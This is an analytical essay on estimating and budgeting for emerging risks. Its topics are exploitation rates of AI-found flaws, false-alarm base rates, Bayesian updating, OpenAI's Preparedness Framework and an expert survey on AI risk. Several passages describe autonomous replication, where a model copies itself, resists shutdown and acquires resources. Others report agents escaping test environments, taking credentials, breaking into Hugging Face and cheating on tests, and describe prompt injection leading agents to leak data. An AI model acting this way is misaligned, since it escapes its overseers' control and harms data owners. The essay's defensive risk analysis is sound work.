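VulnCheck takes these numbers as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Anthropic would also hope for a low rate of attack, since the project was meant to repair flaws before criminals found them. But the recorded repairs cover only a small part of the list. Secrecy, mistaken findings and flaws that aren't worth attacking probably explain more of the low count than the repairs do.

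### Why the counts differ

Google found a lower rate than VulnCheck. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) covers flaws and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. Google's analysts saw attackers use 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431 (reported in Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*).

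| Flaws counted | Share exploited | Time for attacks to appear |
|---|---|---|
| 237,687 published flaws (Cyentia) | About 6% | Many years for the oldest |
| 1,061 flaws found with AI (VulnCheck) | 1.3% | About six months at most |
| 442 flaws credited to Anthropic (VulnCheck) | 0.45% | About seven months at most |
| Flaws disclosed in January to August 2026 (Google Threat Intelligence Group) | 0.23% | Eight months at most |

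Much of the gap between 6% and the other figures comes from differences in how long flaws were tracked. In Cyentia's data, only half of the flaws that attackers eventually used were first attacked within 139 days of publication, and 38% of attempts were aimed at flaws more than ten years old. The recent counts cover a much shorter period. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) also reports that none of the main AI programmes for finding flaws ran for the whole of VulnCheck's half-year. Glasswing started in April, and similar projects at Microsoft and OpenAI followed in May. The 2026 rates will therefore rise, though nobody can yet say how far.

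Some attacks also go undetected, so every rate in the table is too low by an unknown amount. In its report on 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group cautioned that its figures might not include all attacks on previously unknown flaws and could change as investigators discovered past incidents.

Unpublished repairs can distort the figures in the opposite direction. Markovic notes that cloud companies often fix flaws in their own systems without requesting a CVE number. CVE records also have no standard label for flaws found by AI. If AI finds many flaws that companies repair quietly before anyone attacks them, the published flaws are unusually dangerous, and the true share that attackers use is lower than the share in the table.

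### A safe flaw in a dangerous class

Attackers can do a lot of harm even if they exploit only a small share of flaws. Google's 0.23% amounts to 141 exploited flaws in eight months, more than the 127 it counted in all of 2025. The total grew because researchers disclosed many more flaws (10,740 in August, up from 5,045 in January) and possibly because attackers used AI to turn published flaws into working attacks faster.

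Attackers need only one way in, so they choose flaws that are easy to use or that give them a lot of control, and have little reason to use the rest. In February 2026, for example, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software became public after an AI research agent found it. One group of attackers was using it within four days, and five more were by the seventh day. Thousands of other flaws from the same months had no known attacks.

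Suppose a company runs software in which researchers disclose 1,000 flaws in a year, and that each has a 0.23% chance of being one that attackers use. If the flaws are independent of one another, the chance that attackers use none of them is 0.9977 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 10%. There is a 90% chance that they use at least one. A manager who dismissed each flaw in turn as very unlikely to matter would be right about nearly all of them, and would still be wrong to leave the software unpatched. (The 90% is the chance of an attack somewhere in the world. The chance of one at this company is much lower, given how few organisations most exploited flaws reach.)

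A detailed scenario of harm from a new technology is usually wrong in some detail, but the broader fear behind it may be correct. For example, it would be a mistake to count the warnings about CFCs as failed because they did not include the Antarctic ozone hole. A warning as vague as "AI will cause some kind of harm" could hardly turn out false, so it should not count as a success.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

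Critics of precautionary regulation often argue that governments waste money on dangers that don't exist. The European Environment Agency's first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* contained only cases in which people had acted too late. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none that they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched for such cases in the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups. They compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a few books and reports.

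Their test required that a regulator had suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. It also required that later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. On the climate scientists' scale from which they took this phrase, it means a confidence of 67% or more. They looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews, and at individual studies only if there were no reviews. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

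| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Critics who thought fears about nuclear power were exaggerated had looked mainly at accidents and radiation near the plants. Hansen and Tickner replied that radioactive waste and cost also mattered. Nitrites can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal kind of food poisoning. In 1978 the US government decided to lower the amount in bacon and require an additive that blocks the harmful reaction, rather than ban nitrites.

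Two of the four accepted cases were a warning label on saccharin and slow approval of food irradiation in the United States. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and scientists found only later that the mechanism did not seem to apply to people. The third was the 1976 campaign to vaccinate Americans against swine flu. In the fourth, US officials encouraged farmers to plant extra corn in 1971 because they expected a plant disease to destroy much of the harvest. The disease returned but did much less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather. This case is closer to an overestimate of a real danger than to a false alarm.

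Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" and that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings.

### Cox's objection

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox had already criticised an earlier version of this work, published in 2007 with the same 88 cases and the same result. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Cox welcomed the idea of testing precaution against its record, but argued that the criteria classified many highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. According to Cox, the study sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious upper estimate as the true value, or a statistical association between an exposure and a disease as a proven cause. It also took the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risk from dioxin, a toxic pollutant, was real. Criteria like these could classify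 even a non-existent risk as real, which might explain why the study found few false alarms.

The acid rain case gives this objection some support. Hansen and Tickner classed acid rain as a real risk because a US government programme found damage to certain sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir. The programme found no known harm to most forests. Someone who had said the alarm was exaggerated could accept both findings. Classing a risk as real shows that some harm existed, but not that it was as large as people had feared or that the regulation was worth its cost.

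Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that their classification is partly subjective and that other researchers might count differently. Different classifications could greatly change the share of false alarms. Of the 32 cases they considered settled, four were false alarms, or one in eight. If all 32 undecided cases also turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on every one, 36 of the 64 would be false alarms, more than half.

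The definition also leaves out some harmful mistakes. No government restricted the MMR vaccine, so the scare that it caused autism does not count as a regulatory false alarm. But parents in Britain acted on the scare, vaccination rates fell, and large studies found no link. It was a false alarm in the broader sense used here, which covers harmful or wasteful action by anyone.

Cox's objection doesn't undermine the finding that published lists of false alarms are unreliable. The 88 alleged false alarms included damage to the ozone layer, global warming, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, which are real whatever criteria are used. But this evidence doesn't show that false alarms are much rarer than missed warnings, because Hansen and Tickner started from accusations of false alarm, not from all warnings or all regulations, and did not search for missed warnings in the same way. Their figure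 of four in 88 is therefore not an estimate of the share of all warnings that are false, and it doesn't imply that a warning has a 95% chance of being true.

### Imagined and recorded AI harms

The closest equivalent for AI is *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), which compares the risks that developers and researchers worry about with harms that have happened. The developers' worries come from model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models. The cards, taken from Hugging Face in July 2024, contained 37,401 mentions of risks. The researchers' worries come from the MIT Risk Repository, which had collected 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. The actual harms are the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. A language model sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the seven categories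 that the MIT collection already used.

The biggest differences were these:

| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance on AI and loss of human control over decisions | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of mentions) and technical failures (37%), which were also common among the incidents (27% and 24%). They rarely mentioned criminals or propagandists, though fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues describe malicious use as a blind spot for both developers and researchers, but that fits developers much better. Malicious use made up 17% of researchers' mentions, not far from its 22% share of incidents.

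Researchers' biggest mismatch was in the other direction, with 18% of their risks but only 4% of incidents concerning economic, social and environmental harm. They also paid more attention to attacks on AI systems than the record would suggest, since such attacks were 6% of their risks and 1% of incidents. (All of this predates the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.)

The incident database relies on news reports, so it may undercount AI's effects on jobs and inequality, and is weak evidence that researchers worry too much about these effects. A gradual fall in wages across an industry is harder to report than a deepfake video that cheats immigrants out of their savings, because it has no single victim or date, and even economists may struggle to say how much of it AI caused. Rao and colleagues accept that media coverage may bias the database, and argue that slow, widespread harms are less likely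 to appear in the news but no less serious.

Copied text may distort the developers' figures. Of the model cards with a section on risks, 96% had one that exactly duplicated another card's. The comparison included these duplicates, so a few popular models whose risk sections others copied could have a large effect on the percentages.

More importantly, these percentages compare attention with news coverage, so they don't show how many of the imagined risks came true. One warning about cloned voices could be followed by a hundred frauds, and a dozen separate warnings about employment by no recorded incidents. To get a base rate, somebody would have to decide in advance what would count as each warning coming true, set a deadline and check. Surveys that ask experts to rate AI risks can't replace this, because they only collect opinions.

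### Updating from a base rate

Even a good base rate is only a starting point, because evidence about the particular risk should change the estimate. The calculation is simplest with odds. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19, because for each comparable risk that is real there are 19 that aren't. In this form, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the risk is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

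In this invented example, a feared kind of attack on AI agents counts as a real risk if it will cause an incident within ten years. Suppose 5% of comparable risks caused one in that time.

1. Researchers demonstrate the attack in a laboratory. If the risk is real, there was an 80% chance that somebody would have managed this by now. If it isn't, the chance was still 20%, because many things work in a laboratory and nowhere else. The demonstration is four times likelier if the risk is real, so the odds become 4 to 19, or about 17%.
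2. A company then reports a precursor, an attempt that got partway through its systems before a filter stopped it. The chance of such a report was 50% if the risk is real and 5% if it isn't, which makes it ten times likelier. The odds become 40 to 19, or about 68%.

The risk is still unlikely after the demonstration, but more likely than not after the precursor. The precursor is stronger evidence because, if the risk weren't real, it would be much more surprising than the demonstration.

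Multiplying the two numbers assumes that, whether or not the risk is real, the demonstration does not itself make the precursor more or less likely. This assumption often fails. After a well-known demonstration, curious people try the attack on working systems and security teams start looking for it, so reports of near misses become more likely even if no criminal will ever succeed. If the precursor is then only three times as likely when the risk is real as when it is not, the final odds are 12 to 19, and the probability is 39% instead of 68%. In the extreme case, ten news articles about the same demonstration should count as one piece of evidence.

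The starting figure matters at least as much. The same two pieces of evidence, each with its original strength, give very different answers from different base rates:

| Base rate | After the demonstration | After the precursor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 5% | 17% | 68% |
| 20% | 50% | 91% |

The base rate depends on which risks count as comparable, and there is rarely one correct choice. Prompt injection, for example, could belong with software flaws in general, few of which attackers ever use. It could also belong with attacks on AI models, including the tiny image changes that fool a model but have mostly stayed in research, or with SQL injection and similar attacks on databases. People will prefer the comparison that suits their aims, such as software flaws in general to dismiss the risk or database attacks to justify a budget for it.

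A base rate from a narrower group can be much more informative. By Cyentia's count, about 6% of published software flaws ever attract attacks. The study also tested the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which uses what is known about each flaw to estimate daily how likely attackers are to use it. About half of the flaws that scored 0.1 or more attracted attacks, and this group contained 80% of all the flaws that attackers used. Both 6% and 50% can be correct base rates for a flaw in this group, but the second uses more information.

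Narrowing the comparison class can lead to double counting, however. If the class already consists of risks that researchers have demonstrated in a laboratory, its base rate includes the effect of a demonstration, and multiplying by four would count that evidence twice. Very narrow classes also contain few cases. Only a handful of AI attacks have gone from demonstration to precursor, and a rate based on five cases changes by 20 percentage points if one of them turns out differently. It is therefore sensible to choose two or three comparison classes before calculating and to report the result for each. If they give 8% and 68%, as in the table, the estimate should be a wide range.

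## Which criteria identify a risk worth preparing for?

A base rate can give an estimate as wide as 8% to 68%, and an organisation with limited money still has to choose which risks to work on. OpenAI uses five criteria to choose. The security specialists Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy look at the person giving the warning, and other researchers have polled experts or rated evidence and severity separately. Each method helps with part of the choice, but they largely leave out how long a defence takes to build and whether it would also protect against other threats.

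### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides which abilities of its models could cause severe harm and need regular testing. In version 2, from April 2025, an ability becomes a "Tracked Category" only if the risk it creates meets all five criteria:

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm |
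| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A plausible scenario would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using existing tools (such as those of 2021) without advanced AI |
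| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists |

OpenAI acknowledges that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred, and its criteria do not require a past incident. They also set no minimum probability, and a risk counts as plausible if there is a causal path to the harm. The last two criteria narrow the list to risks for which waiting is a bad strategy. Existing defences may deal with a harm that people could already cause without AI, and a company can respond to the first cases of a harm that builds up slowly and can be repaired.

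Three abilities met all five criteria: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI tests models for these abilities before release and sets two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold would make an existing route to severe harm much easier, so it needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" threshold would create a new route to severe harm, so it needs safeguards even during development.

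"Research Categories" are abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all the criteria. OpenAI promised to work out how these abilities might cause harm, develop tests for them and publish summaries where feasible. The categories have no High or Critical thresholds. Nuclear and radiological weapons are in this group, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and now deals with it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

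### Does the rule work for autonomous replication?

OpenAI's framework lists autonomous replication as a Research Category. OpenAI defines it as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources to keep running, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. The previous version tracked it as part of a broader category, but in 2025 OpenAI decided that the threat models, which describe how the harm would happen, were "not yet sufficiently mature".

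OpenAI didn't publish a verdict on each criterion, so outsiders have to judge for themselves. Autonomous replication is probably net new. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades, but they don't change their plans when blocked or earn money to rent servers. The harm might also be irremediable, because copies on machines in many countries could be hard to find and remove.

The risk is partly measurable, because testers can check whether a model can rent a server, copy files to it and start a program there. It is much less clear how a model that does all this would kill thousands of people, so the risk is also weak on plausibility and severity. OpenAI's definition makes these two criteria harder to meet by excluding harm that relies on an ability the company already tracks, such as hacking.

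The exclusion also makes the decision less alarming than it looks. A model that spreads by breaking into computers falls under the cybersecurity category, where a High rating requires safeguards against both criminals and the model's own misbehaviour. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against the model itself. A model that is poor at hacking but good at earning money and renting computers could therefore spread without triggering them.

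Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, raises a more basic objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He argues that defending only against moves one can describe in detail is "doomed", especially for autonomous replication. A system that makes its own plans may find a route that nobody wrote down. Requiring risks to be measurable is also circular, because good tests take staff and money to develop, which companies tend to give to risks they already take seriously. The Research Categories are meant to avoid this problem, but OpenAI set no deadline for producing the missing tests.

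There is also a good case for the requirement. Without a test, a company with only a general worry about a risk can't tell when a model has become dangerous, when to act, or whether a safeguard has helped. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI did not wait for certainty before extending its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and keeping many Astra workloads on hold until they met stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that further tests had led it to conclude that Astra met the threshold, the first model to do so.

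A written threshold also lets outsiders check what a company does. Version 2 committed OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anyone can compare that commitment with OpenAI's decision to let some Astra training continue under its new rules.

However, a threshold is little help if the company misjudges which models need watching. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Basic precautions such as monitoring and isolation should therefore not depend on a test result. They help against many kinds of misbehaviour, including kinds that nobody can measure yet.

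Measurability is a sensible condition for setting a release threshold, but a poor one for deciding whether to prepare. OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, supports this distinction. Published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, it covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, even though OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation and most of its loss-of-control levels as "exploratory". The highest level for loss of control includes a model that can acquire resources despite active countermeasures, which is close to autonomous replication. The bar for harm is also far lower than in the first framework, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

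OpenAI went from having no thresholds for this kind of behaviour to having rough ones in 13 months, and new laws seem to have contributed more to this than any breakthrough in measurement. In September it also began publishing cases of unexpected or concerning model behaviour, starting with six reports in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Such reports can reveal precursors that no test was designed to detect. OpenAI has said it will revise the Preparedness Framework because it needs a broader approach.

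### Judging the person who gives the warning

Sometimes the only evidence is one expert who insists that others have missed something. In their 2017 book *Warnings*, Clarke and Eddy call such people Cassandras, after the woman in Greek myth who could foresee the future but whom nobody believed. They studied disasters that an expert had predicted in vain, and developed a set of questions from these cases. Clarke explained the questions in a video for Big Think:

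- The warner: Is this person a recognised expert who relies on data, has never predicted a disaster before, and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm?
- The decision-maker: Is it clear who can act? Does that person understand the evidence, and would acting on it disrupt their plans?
- The issue: Is it complex or unprecedented, does it sound ridiculous, or would it require enormous changes?
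- The critics: Do they dispute the data or just dismiss the warning, and is somebody paying them?

Clarke considers the warner the most important of the four. He gives the example of Harry Markopolos, an analyst who went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission six times with calculations showing that Bernie Madoff's investment business was a fraud. The officials he met were lawyers who didn't follow the mathematics.

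The questions about the decision-maker and the issue mostly help to predict whether people will ignore a warning, although Clarke says these questions can begin to show who is right and who is Chicken Little. An official who can't follow the mathematics may reject a calculation whether or not it is correct. Clarke notes that people laugh at the idea of an asteroid destroying a city, but their laughter doesn't show whether it could happen. The astronomer David Morrison has a much better argument, which is that large impacts have happened many times in the Earth's history.

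The questions about the warner and the critics are more relevant to whether a warning is true, but Clarke and Eddy derived them from warnings that had already come true. To find out how well the questions work, they would also have to apply them to experts who turned out to be wrong. Suppose that 90% of correct warners pass, but 60% of mistaken ones do too. A correct warner is then only 1.5 times as likely to pass as a mistaken one, so a pass would raise the estimated probability of a risk from 5% to about 7%.

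Questions about the warner also can't separate two predictions made by the same people. Karger and Schell would do well on most of these questions, but only one of the predictions in their 1974 report, the warning about tampered software, came true. The self-copying compiler has not appeared in the same form.

Considering only warnings from people who have never predicted a disaster before is also a crude filter. It excludes people who constantly predict doom, but also people with a long record of correct warnings, who deserve more trust than newcomers.

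The most useful question is what the critics dispute. The climate scientist James Hansen expects the sea to rise much faster than UN projections suggest. When Clarke asked other experts, they accused Hansen of "leaps of faith" but did not say that his data were wrong. Hansen replied that he could not melt Greenland repeatedly to satisfy the scientific method. This narrows the disagreement to the step from the data to the forecast, but it doesn't show who is right, since good data can lead to a bad forecast. Questions like this can help an organisation decide whether to give someone a hearing and pay for a closer look, but they are a weak basis for a large budget.

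### What 272 experts ranked highest

A panel depends less on one person's judgement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, who needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Of the 826 people invited directly or nominated by colleagues, 163 (20%) took part. The other participants responded to a public form or to messages in professional networks. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

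The experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). "Substantial" harm (3) could mean 1 to 99 casualties. "Catastrophic" harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

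They did this for two scenarios. Under "Business as Usual", governments and organisations continue what they are doing but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "Pragmatic Mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
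|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The average scores are so close that the order means little. The categories are also very broad. "Dangerous capabilities" includes deception, weapons development, political strategy and autonomous replication (a model's ability to spread copies of itself), so readers can't infer from its high rating how much to worry about replication. "Competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race one another and release unsafe systems, is both a harm and a cause of other harms.

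The intervals in the table show the uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual opinions varied much more. Experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, particularly for risks with no historical base rate, such as misalignment and power centralisation. When each expert picked three top concerns from the full list, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity.

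Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If these risks were independent, there would be at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by late 2030. Saeri and colleagues caution against combining the results in this way, because they did not ask about the combined chance and the risks are probably correlated.

The percentages may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and they rated the dangers they had chosen to study. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". That standard is loose, because a 20% estimate would meet it even if the right figure were 2%, and the two figures would justify very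 different budgets.

All 24 risks became less severe under pragmatic mitigations, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. Five still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). The chance of catastrophe fell by more than half for competitive dynamics and by about 43% for weapons and cyberattacks.

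The risks that fell furthest are not necessarily the best ones to spend money on. Saeri and colleagues left the mitigations vague, so experts may have imagined different ones. The risks with the largest falls in percentage points had also started high, so they had more room to fall. The experts were not asked which measures would work or what they would cost, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking reflects perceived danger rather than the value of acting.

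### Why rate evidence and severity separately?

An average can also hide the information that matters most for planning. On the Delphi scale, a risk certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, as does a risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm, but the two need very different preparation. Saeri and colleagues avoid part of this problem by reporting the chance of catastrophe as well as the average. But neither figure shows whether it is based on thousands of recorded cases or on informed guesses.

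World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from an international organisation based in Beijing, gives evidence and severity separate entries for five groups of risk. In shortened form, they are:

| Risk group | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents, with strong evidence of fraud and cyberattacks | Substantial harm already |
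| False or misleading information | False content keeps spreading and is hard to detect | Substantial harm, reaching more people |
| Failures in critical systems | More high-risk uses, and growing overreliance | Increasing harm, possibly large effects |
| Effects on society and thinking | Changes in jobs and education still emerging | Limited so far, but building up |
| Catastrophic and existential risks | Mostly capability tests and expert opinion | First harms emerging, with severe potential consequences |

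Multiplying evidence by severity can give the same score to risks that need different responses. If each is rated from 1 to 5, minor invoice fraud with excellent evidence scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a possible catastrophe with very weak evidence scores 1 × 5 = 5. The fraud calls for an ordinary control, such as a phone call before each large payment. The possible catastrophe calls for research to improve the evidence, and for precautions that people could not add afterwards. A single score would also make a risk look safe just because it was poorly studied, the mistake that the AI Futures Project criticised in the early response to COVID-19.

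Separate ratings also make it easier to see why an assessment has changed. A new laboratory demonstration should raise the evidence rating but not the severity rating, unless it also shows that the harm would be larger than expected. Strong evidence that a harm is possible doesn't make it probable, so an estimate of expected loss still needs a probability. For example, researchers have shown thoroughly that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier, but criminals rarely seem to use them.

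The World Internet Conference's ratings for evidence and severity partly overlap. For misuse and crime, the rising number of incidents counts towards both. The severity column also mixes harm that has already occurred with harm that might follow, so a risk can seem mild because it is new. It would be clearer to define severity as the size of the harm if it happens, and to put everything about past cases under evidence. The ratings are qualitative judgements, and some contributors, including co-lead Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, also took part in the Delphi study. Agreement between the ratings and that study is therefore not fully independent confirmation.

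To set priorities, the World Internet Conference uses a second pair of ratings, urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how often harm already occurs, how fast it spreads and how much time remains to intervene. The recommended responses are:

| | Limited consequences | Widespread or lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Contain the harm quickly and warn others | Test before release, and keep a way to take over or shut down the system |
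| Less urgent | Routine management and periodic review | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |

The grid's boxes have no numerical boundaries, so two organisations could put the same risk in different boxes. The grid is still more useful for planning than a ranked list because it connects each kind of risk to an action.

### A combined checklist

A practical checklist can take causal path, severity and reversibility from these methods. It can add which enabling conditions a threat still lacks, since missing conditions partly explain why ransomware took so long to become common. It should also include how long a defence would take to build and whether that defence helps against other threats. The table applies the checklist to prompt injection, which has already led to at least one reported theft, and to autonomous replication. The World Internet Conference classes self-replication as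 a catastrophic risk, and finds only limited real-world exposure to risks in that category.

| Question | Prompt injection | Autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a causal path? | Yes. A model reads a stranger's text, obeys it and gives away data or access | In part. Agents have escaped test environments and taken credentials, but the path from lasting copies to mass harm is vague |
| Which enabling conditions are missing? | Few. Many agents already read outside text and have access to valuable data | The model needs its own files, powerful computers, a way to pay for them, and time before anyone notices |
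| How severe could it be? | Usually limited by what the agent can access | Unknown, and possibly very large |
| Can people reverse it? | They can replace stolen passwords, but they can't recall leaked data | Hosting companies can switch off copies they find, but may not find them all |
| How long does a defence take? | Perhaps weeks for one company to restrict an agent's permissions | Months to secure a developer's systems, and probably years to organise a search for copies across many hosting companies |
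| Does the defence help elsewhere? | Yes, against ordinary mistakes by the agent | Securing and monitoring systems does, but a search for copies has few other uses |

Prompt injection meets almost every criterion for acting now. A company that uses AI agents doesn't need to know how common the attacks are before it limits what an agent can send or spend.

Autonomous replication, which still lacks some necessary conditions, is harder to judge. A model's files are very large, and OpenAI protects its own with encryption, access controls and monitoring, but anyone can download the files of an open-weight model. A copy would still need suitable computers and money, so these are better conditions to watch than access to the files.

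The last two questions matter most here because they split the defence into two parts. Developers have good reasons to secure and monitor their systems even if no model ever replicates, because the same measures help stop human thieves and agents that cheat on tests. The work is also slow, so a developer that started only after a model had begun to spread would be too late. OpenAI began tightening its research systems immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, but about four weeks later many Astra workloads had still not moved to more secure systems.

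A worldwide system for finding and removing copies is harder to justify today because it would be expensive, it has few other uses, and nobody can yet say which kind of model it would have to catch. A more sensible plan is to pay for tests and a basic design now, and to commit in advance to building the system if a particular warning sign appears. That sign has to come early enough to leave time for building. If the system takes two years to build, waiting until a model keeps a copy of itself running on an outside computer could leave too little time. A better trigger would be a model that passes separate tests of earning money, renting a server and copying its own files, even if it has never done all three together.

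## How much should be spent, and when should work start?

Once an organisation has decided to prepare for a risk, it needs a budget and a start date. Simple formulas can supply both if someone can estimate how likely the harm is, how large it would be, and how much a defence would reduce it. These estimates are rough for a risk that hasn't yet caused an incident, but they are often good enough because the right decision changes only when the probability crosses a threshold. The formulas are least reliable when the loss is irreversible or falls on people outside the organisation.

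### The cost–loss rule

The simplest rule compares the price of a defence with the loss it would prevent. If a defence costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *B* when the harm comes, it is worth buying when the probability of the harm, *p*, is high enough:

*p* > *C* / *B*

Suppose an attack would cost a company $100 million, and a $2 million defence would halve that loss. The defence would save $50 million in an attack, so it is worth buying if the probability of an attack is above 4% (2/50). At 5%, the company would spend $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $2.5 million.

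If the company makes twenty separate purchases like this, it spends $40 million. On average, one of the twenty attacks comes, and the defence against it saves $50 million. The other nineteen defences will look wasted, although each was a good decision at the time. There is a 36% chance that none of the attacks comes. A board that judges each purchase by whether an attack followed will conclude that the company spends too much.

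The rule also shows how precise an estimate has to be. If different base rates lead to estimates of 8% and 68%, the company should buy the $2 million defence either way and needn't settle which is right. If the estimates range from 1% to 17%, the decision depends on the true figure, so it may be worth paying for research first.

The loss prevented can be much smaller than the total loss. If the same defence stopped only a tenth of the damage, the threshold would rise from 4% to 20%. The probability must also cover the same period as the defence. A 5% chance over ten years is only about 0.5% in the year covered by an annual subscription. The rule also gives every dollar of loss equal weight. A company that a $100 million loss would bankrupt has reason to act even when the probability is below 4%, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

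### The Gordon–Loeb model

The cost–loss rule gives a yes or no for one defence at a fixed price, but a security budget can usually be larger or smaller. The best-known model for choosing the amount dates from 2002, when two accounting professors, Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a given set of information. In a simplified form, the model has four quantities:

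- *v*, the probability of a breach if the firm spends nothing more
- *L*, the loss from a breach
- *z*, the additional spending
- *S*(*z*, *v*), the probability of a breach that remains after this spending

The firm chooses the *z* that gives the largest net benefit:

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

Each additional dollar usually buys less protection than the one before. One formula with this property is *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1), where α measures how effective the spending is. Suppose the expected loss *vL* is $10 million and α is one per million dollars, so that the first million halves the risk.

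| Total spending | Expected loss that remains | Saved by the last million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 million | |
| $1 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $2 million | $3.33 million | $1.67 million |
| $3 million | $2.5 million | $0.83 million |

The third million saves less than it costs. The best amount is the point at which one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

α*vL* / (α*z* + 1)² = 1, so *z* = (√(α*vL*) − 1) / α

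With these figures, *z* is √10 − 1, or about $2.16 million. The firm still expects to lose about $3.16 million, but reducing that loss further would cost more than it saves.

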